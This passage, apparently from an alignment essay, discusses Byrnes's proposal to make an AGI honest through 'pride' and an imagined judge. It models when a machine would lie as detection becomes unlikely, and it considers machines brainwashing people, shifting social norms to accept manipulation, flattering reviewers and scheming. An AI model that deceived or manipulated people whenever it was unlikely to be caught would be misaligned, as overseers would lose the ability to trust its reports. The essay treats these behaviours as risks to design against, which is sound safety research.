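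AI researchers have an older version of this idea. A machine that tries to maximize the output of its utility function will rewrite the function to give higher numbers, but one that uses its current function to judge the plan to rewrite it will usually reject the plan. Similarly, the imagined Hugh judges the plan to deceive the real Hugh.

The imagined judge can also be someone nobody could manipulate. Some people are guided by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't win the cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it, because it doesn't exist.

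Pride is only one influence on a decision, and Byrnes admits that Alex may go ahead if other considerations outweigh it. So the reply depends on whether pride is stronger than the temptation.

### When nobody could catch the machine

A simple inequality shows what changes with power. Let G be the approval a machine expects to gain from a lie, L what it loses if someone catches it, q the probability of that, and h how bad the plan feels because of pride. The machine lies if

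G > q·L + h

With made-up values of 3 for G and 30 for L, the expected loss is 6 when q is 0.2. This exceeds G, so the machine stays honest even without pride. If the machine is so capable that q falls to 0.0001, the expected loss is only 0.003, so nearly all the restraint has to come from pride.

Power also raises G, because a machine that could rewire a million people's brains might expect a million times as much approval. Pride strong enough to prevent a small lie might not prevent mass brainwashing. The imagined Hugh would presumably find the brainwashing far more appalling than the lie, so h should rise too, but it might not rise as fast as G.

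Byrnes's main evidence that pride doesn't depend on q is introspection. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the listener would hardly mind. But when he is confident that he is right, disagreeing with someone in public barely bothers him, even though he knows they will think less of him. He concludes that he is protecting his self-image as honest and correct rather than his reputation.

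One person's introspection is weak evidence, and his honesty could also be a habit left over from times when people might have caught him. Byrnes compares this kind of feeling to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which doesn't go away immediately even when you know the spider can't get out. But a machine that goes years without being caught might lose the habit.

His pessimist similarly argues that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval. People can start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. In the donation experiment by Izuma and colleagues, non-autistic adults gave more when somebody was watching, which also suggests that imagined observers don't fully replace real ones.

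The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's power was far from absolute. The optimist also suggests that designers might find out why people need this contact and build a machine that doesn't need it.

A reader of the post about Alex and Hugh asked what would correct the imagined judge if its opinions drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was giving an example of something brains can do, not a plan for safe AGI. He said some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. If he is right, such motives are possible, but his examples are people who never had the opportunities a superintelligence would have.

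A machine that respects social norms but wants more approval might also cause drift itself, by gradually changing those norms until people accept the manipulation it had in mind. Byrnes's optimist replies that pride needn't be short-sighted, and that a machine able to plan this far ahead would notice the pattern and dislike what it was becoming.

Making the machine more cautious would not replace pride. Byrnes warns that a ruthless machine that merely fears exposure will wait until it has a really good plan. One reader suggested that a machine with a strong dislike of risk would accept a modest, certain gain instead of gambling on a rebellion. Byrnes answered that the same preference could make it tell people what they want to hear, because they might reject honest advice. He believes some forms of pride can survive extreme inequality of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

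### Two routes to pride

Byrnes describes a spectrum between two ways of coming to take pride in something. In his example, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. At the "person-first" end, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he learns about wine and enjoys their approval, real or imagined. At the "desire-first" end, Bob loves wine, and his pride comes from that.

Byrnes suggests two mechanisms for the desire-first route. Bob's excitement about wine may lead him to admire other people who talk about it, and then to imagine them admiring him. Or his own feelings about wine may affect his sense of how other people feel about him when he talks about it. Byrnes used to think this second effect came from a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. He now suspects that it can occur without that belief, which matters because a very intelligent machine would soon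 correct a false belief. He is still unsure of the details.

Byrnes expects the person-first route to produce an ordinary status drive, as when a machine learns to come across well to Hugh. He doubts that designers would get the chance to stop the machine's values from changing after it learns real honesty but before it learns to fake it. A person's immediate reaction depends on how honest the machine seems, so a system that learns by prediction will probably learn to seem honest first.

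Taking pride in being helpful wouldn't prevent flattery either, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing a point after the other person has suggested agreeing to disagree.

For truthfulness, Byrnes therefore prefers to start from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives don't help with safety by themselves, since a scheming AGI would also want to understand its situation. But he thinks they can grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people, which is how he explains his own scruples about honesty. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". Such an AGI would get little satisfaction from pleasing a reviewer with a wrong answer, because it would know the answer was wrong.

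This kind of pride is also less likely to lead to rivalry. Ana and Ben can both understand why a program fails, but only one can win the week's prize for fixing it. They could still compete to find the answer first.

The weak step is going from loving understanding to sharing it honestly. A scientist can love finding things out and still keep her results secret, or exaggerate them to get money for the next experiment. Byrnes admits that the arrangement looks absurdly convoluted, and that he may like it partly because it resembles his own temperament. He also doesn't know whether the desire-first route requires a machine with human-like emotions. If it does, designers couldn't rely only on labelling concepts the machine has learned from videos.

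This machine would still want approval from real people. Byrnes wants to keep that desire because the machine has to share its insights with someone, and because wanting people's approval also encourages respect for fairness. Some temptation to flatter would therefore remain, and he hopes the other motives would balance it.

### What might be lost with comparison

Removing comparison could make a machine less ambitious, because one that wants only approval may stop improving once its reviewers are fully satisfied. A runner with a rival close behind her has a reason to speed up even if the crowd is already cheering. But effort depends on a + b, so designers can make up for a lower b by raising a, though that also makes flattery more tempting. Curiosity, or pride in beating its own past results, could keep the machine working without that side effect, so ambition looks like the easiest loss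 to replace.

A machine also seems to need other people for calibration, an accurate sense of how good its work is. But it can use their results as information, as in Festinger's drive to evaluate oneself, without getting any reward from being ahead. The wish for approval may be the greater threat to calibration. If imagining praise feels good, a machine has a reason to avoid any comparison that would make the praise harder to imagine. Delight in understanding would give it a reason to seek such comparisons.

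Resistance to bullies is harder to replace. A machine that doesn't mind being behind may let others take more than their share, unlike the agents that fined greedy apple-pickers in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. Byrnes answers that sympathy for victims and ordinary planning are enough. That works when the bully is hurting someone else, but less well when the machine itself is the target, because the bully can threaten it with disapproval and it can't protect itself by coming to see the bully as an enemy.

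Designers might accept a machine that gives up its own computing time without a fight, since it is probably safer than one that defends its share. But it would be dangerous if it also gave up its users' secrets or approved unsafe work to stop someone being angry with it. Making it nearly indifferent to everyone except chosen reviewers would protect it from most bullies, but not from a reviewer who bullies. To resist that reviewer, it would need either enough pride to make giving in feel worse than the reviewer's anger, or support from other reviewers.
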